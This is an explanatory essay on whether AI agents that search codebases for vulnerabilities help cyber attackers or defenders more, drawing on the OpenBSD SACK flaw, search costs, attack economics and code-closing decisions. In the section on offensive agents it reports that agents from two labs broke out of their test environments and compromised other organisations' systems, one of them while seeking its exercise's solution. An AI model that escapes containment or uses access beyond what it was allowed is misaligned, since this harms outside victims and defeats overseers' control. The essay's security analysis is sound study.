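# Do AI agents that read whole codebases favour cyber attackers or defenders?

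## How agents search code for flaws, and what it means to favour one side

Software contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger do what the owner of a system forbids, such as reading private files or crashing a server. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, or a flaw. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, the former to use them and the latter to remove them. Both have searched by hand and with specialised tools for decades, and both can now also delegate the search to an AI agent, which is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, reading files and running tools by itself. Recent agents can search a whole codebase, which is all the source code of a program. Researchers and companies disagree about which side gains more from this, partly because they mean different things by "gain".

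### The life of a flaw

An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change meant to remove one. Patches come from a program's maintainers. For open-source software, whose code anyone may read, the maintainers are often unpaid volunteers.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) divides the life of a vulnerability into seven stages: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting (when someone automates the exploit so unskilled people can run it) and death. A flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, went through most of these stages.

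The flaw dates from 1998, when OpenBSD's developers added a feature called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, to the code for TCP, the protocol that delivers data across the internet in the right order. SACK lets a receiving computer report which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. The new code checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this omission was harmless alone, but combined with another mistake in the same code, it let a remote computer crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP.

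Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years, although outside researchers found a different one in the same SACK code in 2019. The maintainers fixed that one promptly, according to Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*. The older flaw remained a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the maintainers and therefore unpatched, until Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model built by Anthropic, found it in early 2026.

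OpenBSD fixed the flaw in March with a three-line patch (OpenBSD, 2026) that adds the missing check and a guard against the crash. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the fix came out two weeks before Anthropic's announcement and that OpenBSD listed it as a reliability fix. Plura adds that probably nobody had ever used the flaw in practice.

A published patch turns a zero-day into an N-day, a vulnerability that is publicly known but still open on every machine without the fix. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a guide from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, therefore treats a fix being ready and its being deployed as separate events. A company that runs the software itself, as with web-based email, can deploy a fix as soon as it is ready, without its users needing to know. OpenBSD users have to install fixes themselves. The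 notice by bluhm (2026) in *OpenBSD Errata* offered ready-made updates for three types of processor, and everyone else had to apply the change to the source code and rebuild the core of the system.

Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw for years after a fix is available. In February 1996 a researcher disclosed a flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. Someone released an automated exploit that June. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh found that reported break-ins rose sharply only in August, six months after the fix, and continued until November 1998. They counted only incidents that victims chose to report, so the real number was surely higher, and some of the later decline may be due to people tiring of reporting. In their view, the patch never reaches every machine, and attacks end when owners retire the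 last vulnerable machines or attackers lose interest.

### Three ways to search

Fuzzing means running a program with many random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. It needs little understanding of the code and scales well, but Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) point out in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that it may never reach some paths through the program. To find the OpenBSD flaw, for example, a fuzzer would have had to produce a report of received data whose start lay far outside anything in real traffic, while the rest of the connection was in the right state.

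Static analysis examines code without running it. Some tools compare the code with known dangerous patterns, while others trace where data from an outsider can travel inside the program. Bajaj and colleagues describe the method as an over-approximation because it covers behaviour that the program could never show when run, which leads to false alarms. Pattern-matching tools can also find only patterns that somebody has already written down.

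An agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to check. It can also use a fuzzer or a static analyser. The agent uses the result of each test to decide what to guess next, whereas earlier uses of machine learning mostly labelled pieces of code as risky or safe.

Anthropic described its own loop in general terms in April 2026. The harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, was simple. Carlini and colleagues placed a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model looked for possible flaws in the code, ran the program to confirm or reject them, and repeated this as often as necessary. Each run ended with either a statement that there was no bug or a report with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. Many copies of the model worked at once on different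 parts of the program so that they would not keep finding the same bug. A final copy reviewed the reports and filtered out real but trivial bugs, and human experts checked the most serious bugs before Anthropic contacted the maintainers.

Much depends on how the agent tests its guess. The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, and a standard tool detects these automatically. An earlier Anthropic model produced 112 bug reports on the Firefox browser, all of them genuine. No such tool exists for a web page that shows one customer another customer's invoices, since nothing crashes. The Firefox result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents are right about flaws that a tool cannot confirm.

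### What the OpenBSD search cost

Carlini and colleagues ran their loop on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, of which the SACK crash was the most serious. The run that found the crash cost under $50.

The $50 cost of the successful run is misleading, as Carlini and colleagues warn, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run costs *c* and has a probability *p* of finding the flaw, the expected cost up to the first success is *c*/*p*. The thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total, so *c* averages less than $20, and one success in a thousand suggests that *p* is about 0.001. The expected cost is therefore close to $20,000, about four hundred times the $50. One success is thin evidence for *p*, and the runs were not identical, so the true cost of finding this flaw again from scratch could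 be several times higher or lower.

Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, made the same point about human hackers. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, but the cost of an intrusion includes the effort spent on them.

The larger figure is a fairer measure of what the search cost, though it seems to cover only the runs and not the work of the people who built the harness and checked the reports. The same team spent an amount of the same order, roughly $10,000, on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Whether this is good value depends on who is paying, because a maintainer can use nearly all of the several dozen findings, while an attacker may have use for only one or two. The $50 figure is closer to the real cost for someone who already knows where to look, as anyone who reads a published patch does.

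### Settings belong to whoever runs the software

A program with no mistakes in its code can still be insecure because of its settings. In *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Scarfone and Mell (2010) distinguish software flaws, which are unintended errors in design or coding, from security configuration issues, which are choices of settings that weaken security. They argue that every system has configuration issues, because settings involve trade-offs. Their example is the number of wrong passwords a system allows before it locks an account. A limit of one gives the best protection against guessing, but it locks out any user who makes a typing error, and it lets an attacker lock out the whole staff by entering one wrong password for each person.

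In 2023 the US security agencies NSA and CISA listed the ten most common misconfigurations their teams had found in large organisations. The list included default passwords, accounts with too many rights and networks without internal barriers. One of their assessment teams took control of an organisation's whole Windows domain in less than a working day, because the employee they had tricked into opening a malicious file had administrator rights.

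An agent that reads configuration faces a different task from one that reads code. Open-source code is the same for everyone, so an attacker can download it and search it for flaws. An organisation's settings are usually visible only to the organisation itself, at least until someone breaks in. Reading the settings is also not enough to tell what is wrong, because a payroll clerk needs access to the payroll database but an intern should not have it. *JAF* (2026), which describes a system of agents that sort cloud misconfigurations by urgency, adds that the risk of one setting depends on all the others, since a safeguard elsewhere may protect against a weakness.

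Flaws in code and errors in permissions are also repaired differently. Maintainers can fix a flaw for every user of a program with one patch, but each operator has to correct its own permissions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) makes this argument about AI coding agents that companies have given too much access. Such a problem isn't listed in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and a software update alone rarely fixes it, because someone has to reduce the agent's access. CVE counts will therefore leave out a good part of what agents can find, whether they work for attackers or defenders.

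### The offence-defence balance

The idea of a balance between attack and defence comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis defined it in a way scholars still use, saying that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divided this into two questions. The first, which matters most for arms races, is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second, which matters most in a crisis, is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. Jervis also observed that people judge the balance badly. Bismarck's quick victories convinced European leaders that attack would win the next war too, but trench warfare in the First World War favoured the defenders.

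Territory and armies have no close equivalent in computing, and the skills for breaking into a system are largely those for protecting it. In Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the measure includes what each side stands to gain as well as what it pays. It compares two differences:

(benefit of offence − cost of offence) and (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. The attack probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence only tens of millions, so on cost alone the defenders did better. But both sides valued the Iranian programme at roughly $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to care about these costs. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for a single operation, which one reviewer called a likely outlier. Still, they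 show that a cheap defence does not deter an attacker who values the goal highly enough.

In a shorter brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) imagines both sides racing to find flaws scattered at random through a system. If there are very many flaws, the defenders are unlikely to find all of them first. But defenders have full access to their own systems, and software makers can check for common errors before release. How well an organisation uses these advantages depends on its skill, so Slayton concludes that the balance between offence and defence is meaningful only for particular operations between particular adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

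That makes "does AI favour attackers?" a poor question as it stands. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports no consensus on which side has the advantage today, and instead examines the narrower question of which side AI will shift the advantage towards. We can answer that without knowing which side is ahead now.

### Finding more, gaining more, suffering less

People who say that AI favours one side may mean that this side finds more flaws, which can be checked by counting. By that measure, AI favoured the defenders of OpenBSD, because Anthropic found several dozen problems and the maintainers heard about the worst of them before the public did. But that count depends on who ran the search, since attackers who had done the same runs would have found the same problems.

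They may instead mean that one side gains more when both have equal skill and money. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to how scholars of war define the balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises as how much each side must invest, relative to the other, to win. The usual argument for the attacker, repeated in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), is that an attacker needs one usable flaw while a defender has to secure every point of entry. This kind of advantage is hard to measure because the National Academies found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in this field, and real opponents seldom have equal budgets.

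Favouring one side can also mean that it fares better in the end, which for defenders means suffering less harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms become more likely or more damaging when the balance between offence and defence shifts towards offence. This link holds only while defenders make an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whatever the balance would otherwise be. For example, an OpenBSD machine whose owner skipped the March 2026 update can still crash because of a flaw that defenders found first and fixed in three lines.

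## The case that attackers gain more

Attackers and defenders can use the same agents, so anyone who expects attackers to gain more has to explain why the agents help them more. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They use the term "equivalence classes" for abilities that serve both sides. For example, a tool that writes patches and tests can also write exploits. But they think attackers will gain more, though only in the short term, because attacking and defending place different demands on the tool. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, which considers newer models.

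### One flaw is enough

"Attackers need just one successful exploit," Guo and colleagues write, while defenders must guard against every threat. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maintainers have a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one. Their chance of fixing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average five flaws would remain.

The attacker still has to find one of those five, which is harder than finding one of a hundred. Guo and colleagues hypothesise that chance may help the attacker. AI output varies from run to run, so two searches of the same code may find different flaws, and defenders who spend more than the attacker may still miss the ones the attacker finds. Whether this holds depends on how often independent searchers find the same flaw, which researchers can measure.

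The security specialist Bejtlich (2009) answered the one-flaw argument in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointing out that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to start responding. Someone who breaks into a company's network usually has more to do, such as gaining extra rights, moving to other machines and copying data out. The same multiplication that worked against the maintainers applies to these steps. If an intrusion takes seven steps and each carries a 20% chance of detection (again invented), the intruder finishes unnoticed only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the time.

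Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, which they rarely are. A company that keeps no logs may miss all seven steps. Bejtlich concedes that security teams often can't see enough, because other departments own the computers. Noticing an intruder also doesn't help much if the data has already gone, and some attacks, such as one meant only to crash an OpenBSD machine, have no later steps.

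It is less clear how well agents handle the later steps of an intrusion. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) counted 52 papers on agents that find vulnerabilities and 50 on agents that exploit them, but only 13 on what follows a break-in, two on keeping access and three on getting data out. They think this reflects ethical worries as well as the difficulty models have in staying hidden for long, so the counts are poor evidence of what agents can do. According to Happe and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Defenders therefore shouldn't rely on agents failing partway through an attack, though they may still be able to detect them.

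### Attackers can afford to fail

Guo and colleagues argue that agents' mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. A monitoring tool that raises false alarms disrupts normal work, and one that misses a single intruder may leave the whole network compromised. An attacker whose agent fails can try again or move on to another target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that "AI agents do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers".

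Researchers tend to give offensive agents more autonomy than defensive ones, which fits this argument. Shahriar and colleagues found that 39 of 47 offensive systems worked from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. They attribute much of the gap to deliberate caution on the defensive side. But researchers often run offensive agents in sealed test environments, where a failed attack harms nobody, so these counts are weak evidence of how criminals would use such agents.

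The consequences of a failed attack also depend on the attacker. A thief who will take any victim loses little from a failed attempt, while a spy who wants one particular ministry's files may alert the ministry. Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers who need stealth will avoid unpredictable tools. They reply that phishing kits, ready-made packages for tricking people into giving up passwords, were also unreliable at first but still made money at scale. This is a good answer for thieves, but not for spies, because a failed attempt may alert the one target they want.

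Defenders also do some work in which failure is cheap. Nearly all of Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD missed the SACK flaw, and the only loss was the price of the runs. An agent's unreliability becomes a problem when a defender lets it block traffic or change software that people are using.

### An exploit is easier to check than a patch

In their essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), Thomas and Erin Ptacek describe exploits as "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". An agent can run its exploit, see whether it worked and try again without asking anyone. Zhuo and colleagues add that such clear results suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

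A patch has to stop the exploit without breaking anything else, and few programs come with a full list of what must keep working. Test results often reflect this difficulty. For example, in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agents scored 43.7% at exploiting smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain) but only 23.4% at patching them.

However, a working exploit also helps the defender test a patch, since a patch that fails to stop it is plainly wrong. A good patch must also leave legitimate use intact, which Huang and colleagues checked by replaying past legitimate transactions. Where a program has thorough tests, its maintainers can check a patch almost as automatically as an attacker checks an exploit. How much software has such tests would have to be measured, but an old router that nobody maintains probably has none. The attacker's advantage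 is also smaller for flaws that don't cause a crash, because it is harder to confirm that the exploit worked.

### Patches take time to install

Guo and colleagues cite a figure showing that hospital systems take an average of 471 days to install fixes. Staff have to test each fix, resolve conflicts with other software, roll it out and check the result. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the published fix and write an exploit for the machines that lack it.

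AI makes this worse if it speeds up attackers but not the installation of patches. Suppose, to take invented figures, that attackers used to need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit and agents cut this to one day. A hospital that takes 471 days to install the patch used to be open to attack for 441 days and is now open for 470, which is 7% longer. A company that takes 31 days used to be open for one day and is now open for 30. Faster exploits therefore do the most harm to organisations that patch fairly promptly and make little difference to the slowest.

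Installing fixes could become faster. Guo and colleagues knew of no work on AI that deploys fixes, but they expected agents to speed up testing and the search for conflicts. The Ptacek essay expresses less concern about Chrome, iOS and Android than about other software, partly because they update themselves. It expresses more concern about routers, printers and similar devices in regional banks and hospitals, where somebody may have to drive to the site and press a button.

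### Why small targets used to be safe

Many of those devices have been full of flaws for years with little consequence. The Ptacek essay attributes this to a "scarcity of elite attention". The best exploit developers spent months learning how browsers handle fonts because a browser exploit was worth the effort. They hardly looked at less glamorous software, and companies came to treat it as a small risk. The essay predicts that attackers with cheap agents will "just aim at everything".

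In their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user is worth $1 to the attacker and the exploits cost $50,000 and $1 million. Attacking the popular program then makes $9 million, while attacking the small one loses $40,000. If agents cut the cost of the small program's exploit to $2,000, that attack makes $8,000.

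Attackers also spend money on each target, for instance to study how it is set up. If this is the main cost, then

expected profit = targets × success rate × gain per success − targets × cost per target

The figures in this table are invented too. Only the cost per target differs between the columns.

| | Human expert | AI agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targets | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% |
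| Gain per success | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per target | $500 | $5 |
| Total gain | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit | −$4,800,000 | $150,000 |

An attacker breaks even when the success rate equals the cost per target divided by the gain per success. That rate is 25% for the expert and 0.25% for the agent, so attacks that succeed 1% of the time are profitable only with the agent.

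The cost per target varies enormously. Huang and colleagues report that their top agent's attempts to exploit smart contracts cost $2.39 per case. But they built the test from contracts that attackers had already exploited, so every case contained a usable flaw. A thief searching at random would also pay to search many contracts that had none. By contrast, the search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost nearly $20,000.

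Agents may also increase what attackers gain from each successful attack. Ransomware criminals, who lock a victim's files until the victim pays, treat all victims alike because they have no time to read the files. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The cheapest models could process them all for $60 to $100, less than $1 per employee. One model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with more than 95% precision. Models also found secrets that could be used for blackmail, such as an affair between colleagues.

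In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought models were still worse than experts at finding flaws, and expected the main danger to be in small, poorly protected programs. Models have since found flaws in well-defended systems such as OpenBSD, so these systems are now at risk too.

The table's weakness is that it assumes nothing else changes. If defenders use agents too, the success rate may fall, and the attack loses money once the rate drops below 0.25%. To get it that low, defenders would have to stop three in four of the attacks that now succeed, which is hard but much easier than removing every flaw. Attackers may also still need people for some of the work. The agent's 10,000 attempts produce 100 victims, and if negotiating with each one and collecting the money takes $1,500 of somebody's time, the profit disappears. Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, argued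 that attackers have limited resources and must choose where to use them. Agents remove much of that limit on searching, but they don't necessarily make it easier to collect money from victims.

Guo and colleagues allow for some of this in a model where the chance that an attack succeeds depends on what both sides spend. Their forecast depends on whether an extra dollar spent on attack raises that chance by more than an extra dollar spent on defence lowers it. They expect that it will at first, but they infer this from the differences between the two sides rather than measuring it. The answer probably also varies between defenders. Guo and colleagues note that large organisations have far more computing power and expertise than individual attackers, so an extra dollar could have more effect for the attacker when the target is a dental practice, but more for the defender when it is a bank.

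### Should defenders build agents that attack?

Zhuo and colleagues accept most of the case for the attacker, and conclude that defenders should build offensive agents. They don't expect the safeguards in AI models to stop criminals, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it outside the developer's control and retrain it not to refuse. Defenders would therefore need comparable agents to learn what such attackers can do. Zhuo and colleagues would confine these agents to cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks, and log everything they do. Developers would then use what the agents found to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

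The obvious objection to offensive agents is that they might escape their developers' control. Happe and colleagues compare them with biological weapons, which require an expensive laboratory, whereas distributing an existing AI model costs very little. They also report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments during evaluations of their hacking ability and compromised other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent was trying to get the solution to its exercise.

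Zhuo and colleagues argue that today's access controls fail because models leak or other people reproduce them, yet their own plan depends on access controls. Their best defence is that attackers will build such agents anyway, so a leak would add little. This is convincing only if attackers are already close to having agents as good as the leaked ones.

Keeping offensive abilities away from everyone can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of the victims of the OpenAI agent. According to Happe and colleagues, it first tried to investigate the break-in with an Anthropic model, but the model refused because of its safeguards, so the company had to use an open-weight model instead.

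## The case that defenders gain more in the end

Carlini and colleagues, who ran the OpenBSD search, concede that attackers may gain more from AI models at first. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, once both sides have adopted the models and security has reached what they call a new equilibrium. They describe the past twenty years as a fairly stable equilibrium, in which attackers refined their techniques but attacks kept the same basic form. They also argue that most security tools have ended up helping defenders more than attackers, including fuzzing, which caused similar alarm when it was new. But they warn that the transition "may be tumultuous".

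Before these models existed, Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) said that AI could give defenders a "decisive advantage". In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza, who heads security products at Google Cloud, more cautiously predicted that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, made the most confident forecast. After a joint project with Anthropic, it wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) that defenders can now win "decisively".

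Anthropic and Google sell the tools they recommend, and the forecast is mostly an argument rather than a measurement.

### Four phases of defence

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, wrote an essay with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron in October 2025 on how defenders might get there. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, they foresee four overlapping phases:

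1. AI tools let many more people do the work of a vulnerability researcher. Something similar happened when programs such as IDA Pro made it easier to work out what compiled software does.
2. Companies turn this research into a routine operation that they can repeat at scale, which the essay calls "VulnOps".
3. Software makers build the search into their delivery process, so that agents find and patch flaws before the code goes into use.
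4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run, including software they bought, without waiting for the vendor.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron call all of this speculation, and they spend more of the essay on attackers than on defenders. They also see problems with the last phase. For example, a hospital that patches a vendor's program itself might break it, and it isn't clear who would then be liable.

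### Searching before release

Parts of the third phase already exist. Betz (2026), in *The 4 lessons that guided AI Threat Defense*, reports that Google continuously scans the code of products such as Search, Android and Chrome, and has built the scanning tools into its development pipelines. Discourse (2026), a much smaller company that makes forum software, runs an AI search lasting several days in every release cycle. When an agent finds a possible flaw, it must write a test that demonstrates the flaw on a working copy of the program before a person looks at it. One monthly release contained fixes for 50 security issues found this way. Discourse estimates that a full scan would cost $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 under a subscription.

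These tests can catch some of the many flaws in web software that don't cause a crash. For instance, a test can check whether one user can read another's private messages.

Searching first is a real advantage. Suppose that each run of an agent has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, that the maintainers make *n* runs before release, and that attackers make *m* runs afterwards. If the runs are independent, the chance that the maintainers miss the flaw and the attackers find it is

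(1 − *p*)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ]

If attackers and defenders make the same number of runs with equally good agents, the chance that attackers find a flaw and defenders miss it is at most 25%. For an easy flaw that each run has a 30% chance of finding, it is about 3% with ten runs on each side. For a flaw as hard to find as the OpenBSD crash, where each run has around a 0.1% chance, it is about 23% with a thousand runs on each side.

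This helps maintainers, but a program with 100 such hard flaws would still leave attackers about 23, and they may need only one. Attackers may also have a better model next year than the maintainers had at release, so maintainers would have to search their old code again whenever models improve. Projects that develop in public, as Discourse does, also lose part of their lead, because anyone can read new code while the maintainers are still checking it.

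### Knowing the system from inside

deSouza made a broader argument in July 2026, in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender’s advantage*. An attacker has to probe a company from outside, while the company knows where its machines are, how its applications behave and which team is responsible for each. AI can combine this knowledge, which used to be scattered across separate tools.

Google's own scanning offers some support. According to Betz, the best results came from combining a model, a harness and an expert on the product. A weaker model with a good harness and a good expert did better than the best model without them. Software makers usually have such experts, and most attackers don't. But Betz gives no figures, and a determined attacker can study a product for months.

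deSouza's main example is the bank Morgan Stanley, a customer for Google's security products. The bank reportedly cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. But going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of about 97%, so the two figures probably measure different things. Neither shows whether fewer attacks succeeded.

A company also has this inside view only if somebody has put it together. In the April article, deSouza describes organisations that track vulnerabilities in local spreadsheets, overlook some systems and fail to patch even the servers that control staff logins. A defender's agent given such records would start with a poor map of the network. An attacker's agent that scanned the same network from outside might find machines the owner had forgotten.

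### One patch for every user

One patch protects everyone who installs it, whereas attackers usually have to put some effort into each target. This favours defenders most when one company both writes and runs the software. Discourse, for example, can send a patch to every forum it hosts within hours.

This advantage is easy to overstate. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes a video in which Nicholas Carlini talks about the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux. Carlini says that the maintainers deployed patches, so anyone who runs the software is no longer vulnerable, but this is true only of people who installed the patches.

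Carlini and colleagues are more careful in their written account. They urge operators to turn on automatic updates wherever possible and to treat security fixes in the components they use as urgent. Software makers often hold a fix back until the next scheduled release unless someone is already exploiting the flaw, and Carlini and colleagues think this may have to change. They also want more fixes that people can install without restarting anything.

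### Fewer flaws left to find

Mozilla's optimism depends on machines matching human researchers at finding software flaws. Until recently, the best researchers could find flaws that fuzzers missed by reasoning through the source code. This favoured attackers, who could spend months of expert work on a single flaw that defenders' tools were unlikely to find. If machines can find every flaw that people can, finding any of them will take little effort, and attackers will gain much less from those months of work.

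Mozilla's team reports that it has seen no type of flaw that humans can find but Claude Mythos Preview can't. It also hasn't seen the model find a flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. This matters because defenders could never finish if each new model revealed new types of flaw. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite". But this is one team's experience with one browser, and recognising in hindsight that a person could have found a flaw is easier than finding it. The number of flaws may also be very large, even if it is finite. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws from this search.

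Removing old flaws helps only if developers add new ones more slowly. One way to add fewer is to write programs in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. Mozilla has used Rust for years but couldn't stop all its other work to rewrite decades of older code. AI may make such rewriting practical. Betz reports that Google is using AI to move critical code into memory-safe languages, and is replacing less important outside components with its own code. Because that replacement code is new, it will need checking too.

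Safer languages still allow some flaws. Mozilla points out that Rust prevents only certain types, though very common ones. Carlini and colleagues even found a memory error in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers, although it was written in a memory-safe language. Code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory, which requires switching off some of the language's protection. The flaw would let a customer crash the shared machine, but the model failed to build a working exploit that did anything worse.

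Developers can also prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof rules out whole classes of error for every possible input, which searching for bugs cannot do. But it covers only what the specification includes, and it would not reveal that a hospital had given an intern access to the payroll.

### Should projects hide their code?

Attackers can see as much of open-source software's code as defenders can. In 2026 some organisations responded by closing their code. Cal.com, a scheduling software company, closed its code in April after five years as open source. Pumfleet's *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* compares open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet adds that different AI security products found different flaws, so the company couldn't establish what was secure. Cal.com kept a separate open version for hobbyists.

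England's health service followed on 29 April, when NHS England issued guidance telling staff to make all open-source repositories private by default by 11 May, according to HSJ, a British publication on health management. A repository stores a project's code and its history online. Researchers with access to Claude Mythos Preview had warned NHS England that the model could find serious flaws in open-source software used across the service. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

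Kimmich and John (2026) report in *Open by Default After AI* that estimates of the number of repositories closed by mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. Näder (2026), writing for a group that campaigns for free software, says in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations have been closed since May. At least 152 disappeared from public view between the start of September and late November.

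Critics say that closing the code came too late. Terence Eden, who formerly worked on open technology for the NHS, argues in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that others have already copied all the code, and that AI models may contain copies too. This objection applies more strongly to the NHS's decision than to Cal.com's. Pumfleet says that Cal.com's production code has diverged significantly from the public version, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data, so old copies should be less useful to an attacker.

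Eden and Discourse also argue that agents don't need the source. Agents can analyse compiled programs and probe running websites, and a web application sends much of its code to every visitor's browser. Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview on closed-source software, so this is possible in practice. But the argument depends on how much longer a search takes without the source, which neither Pumfleet nor Discourse measures.

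Discourse also objects that closing the code leaves only the company's staff to inspect it fully, while attackers can still study the product from outside. Hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches to Discourse. However, its 50 recent fixes came from its own scans, which it could have run just as well on private code. Discourse suspects that companies close their code mainly to keep it from competitors and use security as a convenient reason. Discourse's business is built on open source, so it has an interest in this dispute too.

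The UK's Government Digital Service took a middle position on 14 May in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepted that published code helps attackers by making their search faster and more targeted, and that AI may increase this effect. But it considered the advantage "usually incremental" compared with how many flaws a system has and how quickly its owners fix them. It told departments to keep code open by default and close it only where they could describe a specific, credible route to harm. It also warned that private code can make teams feel less urgency about fixing flaws, and becomes harder to reopen over time.

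Kimmich and John add that downloadable models now match the best restricted ones within months, so a decision to close code because of one restricted model soon goes out of date. But if more attackers have capable agents, hiding the code seems to become more useful, unless those agents work nearly as well without seeing it.

The case for defenders contains a tension over whether agents need source code to find flaws. If they do, the owners of closed programs have a real advantage, and Cal.com had a point. If they don't, closing code achieves little, but holding the source is also less of an advantage. These positions may be reconcilable if the source matters more for fixing flaws than for finding them. An attacker can work from the running program, but a maintainer needs the code to write and test a good patch.

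### What the forecast depends on

The transition has been hard on maintainers. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux developer, who says AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong but have recently become good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on these reports. Willison therefore supported Anthropic's decision to give trusted teams its model first. Anthropic announced that programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026), where it hopes for a "durable advantage" for defenders but says they must act now and that the work might take years.

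In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. But some software has nobody to patch it. Carlini and colleagues ask companies to plan for a critical flaw in a program they no longer support but own because they bought its developer.

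Mozilla's claim that defenders can find all the flaws assumes that people can still understand how the software works. Mozilla warns that as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex to understand, and their flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as agents get better at finding them.

Carlini and colleagues give no date for their equilibrium, so a few bad years for defenders would not refute their forecast. Attacks in those years could do a great deal of damage before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.

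## The case that the result depends on who is defending

The same agent may help a browser maker with a large security team and harm a hospital that runs ten-year-old software. Like Slayton, some researchers therefore doubt that a single balance exists. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suggest that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than "the" balance. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) writes that the advantage from AI tools is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool.

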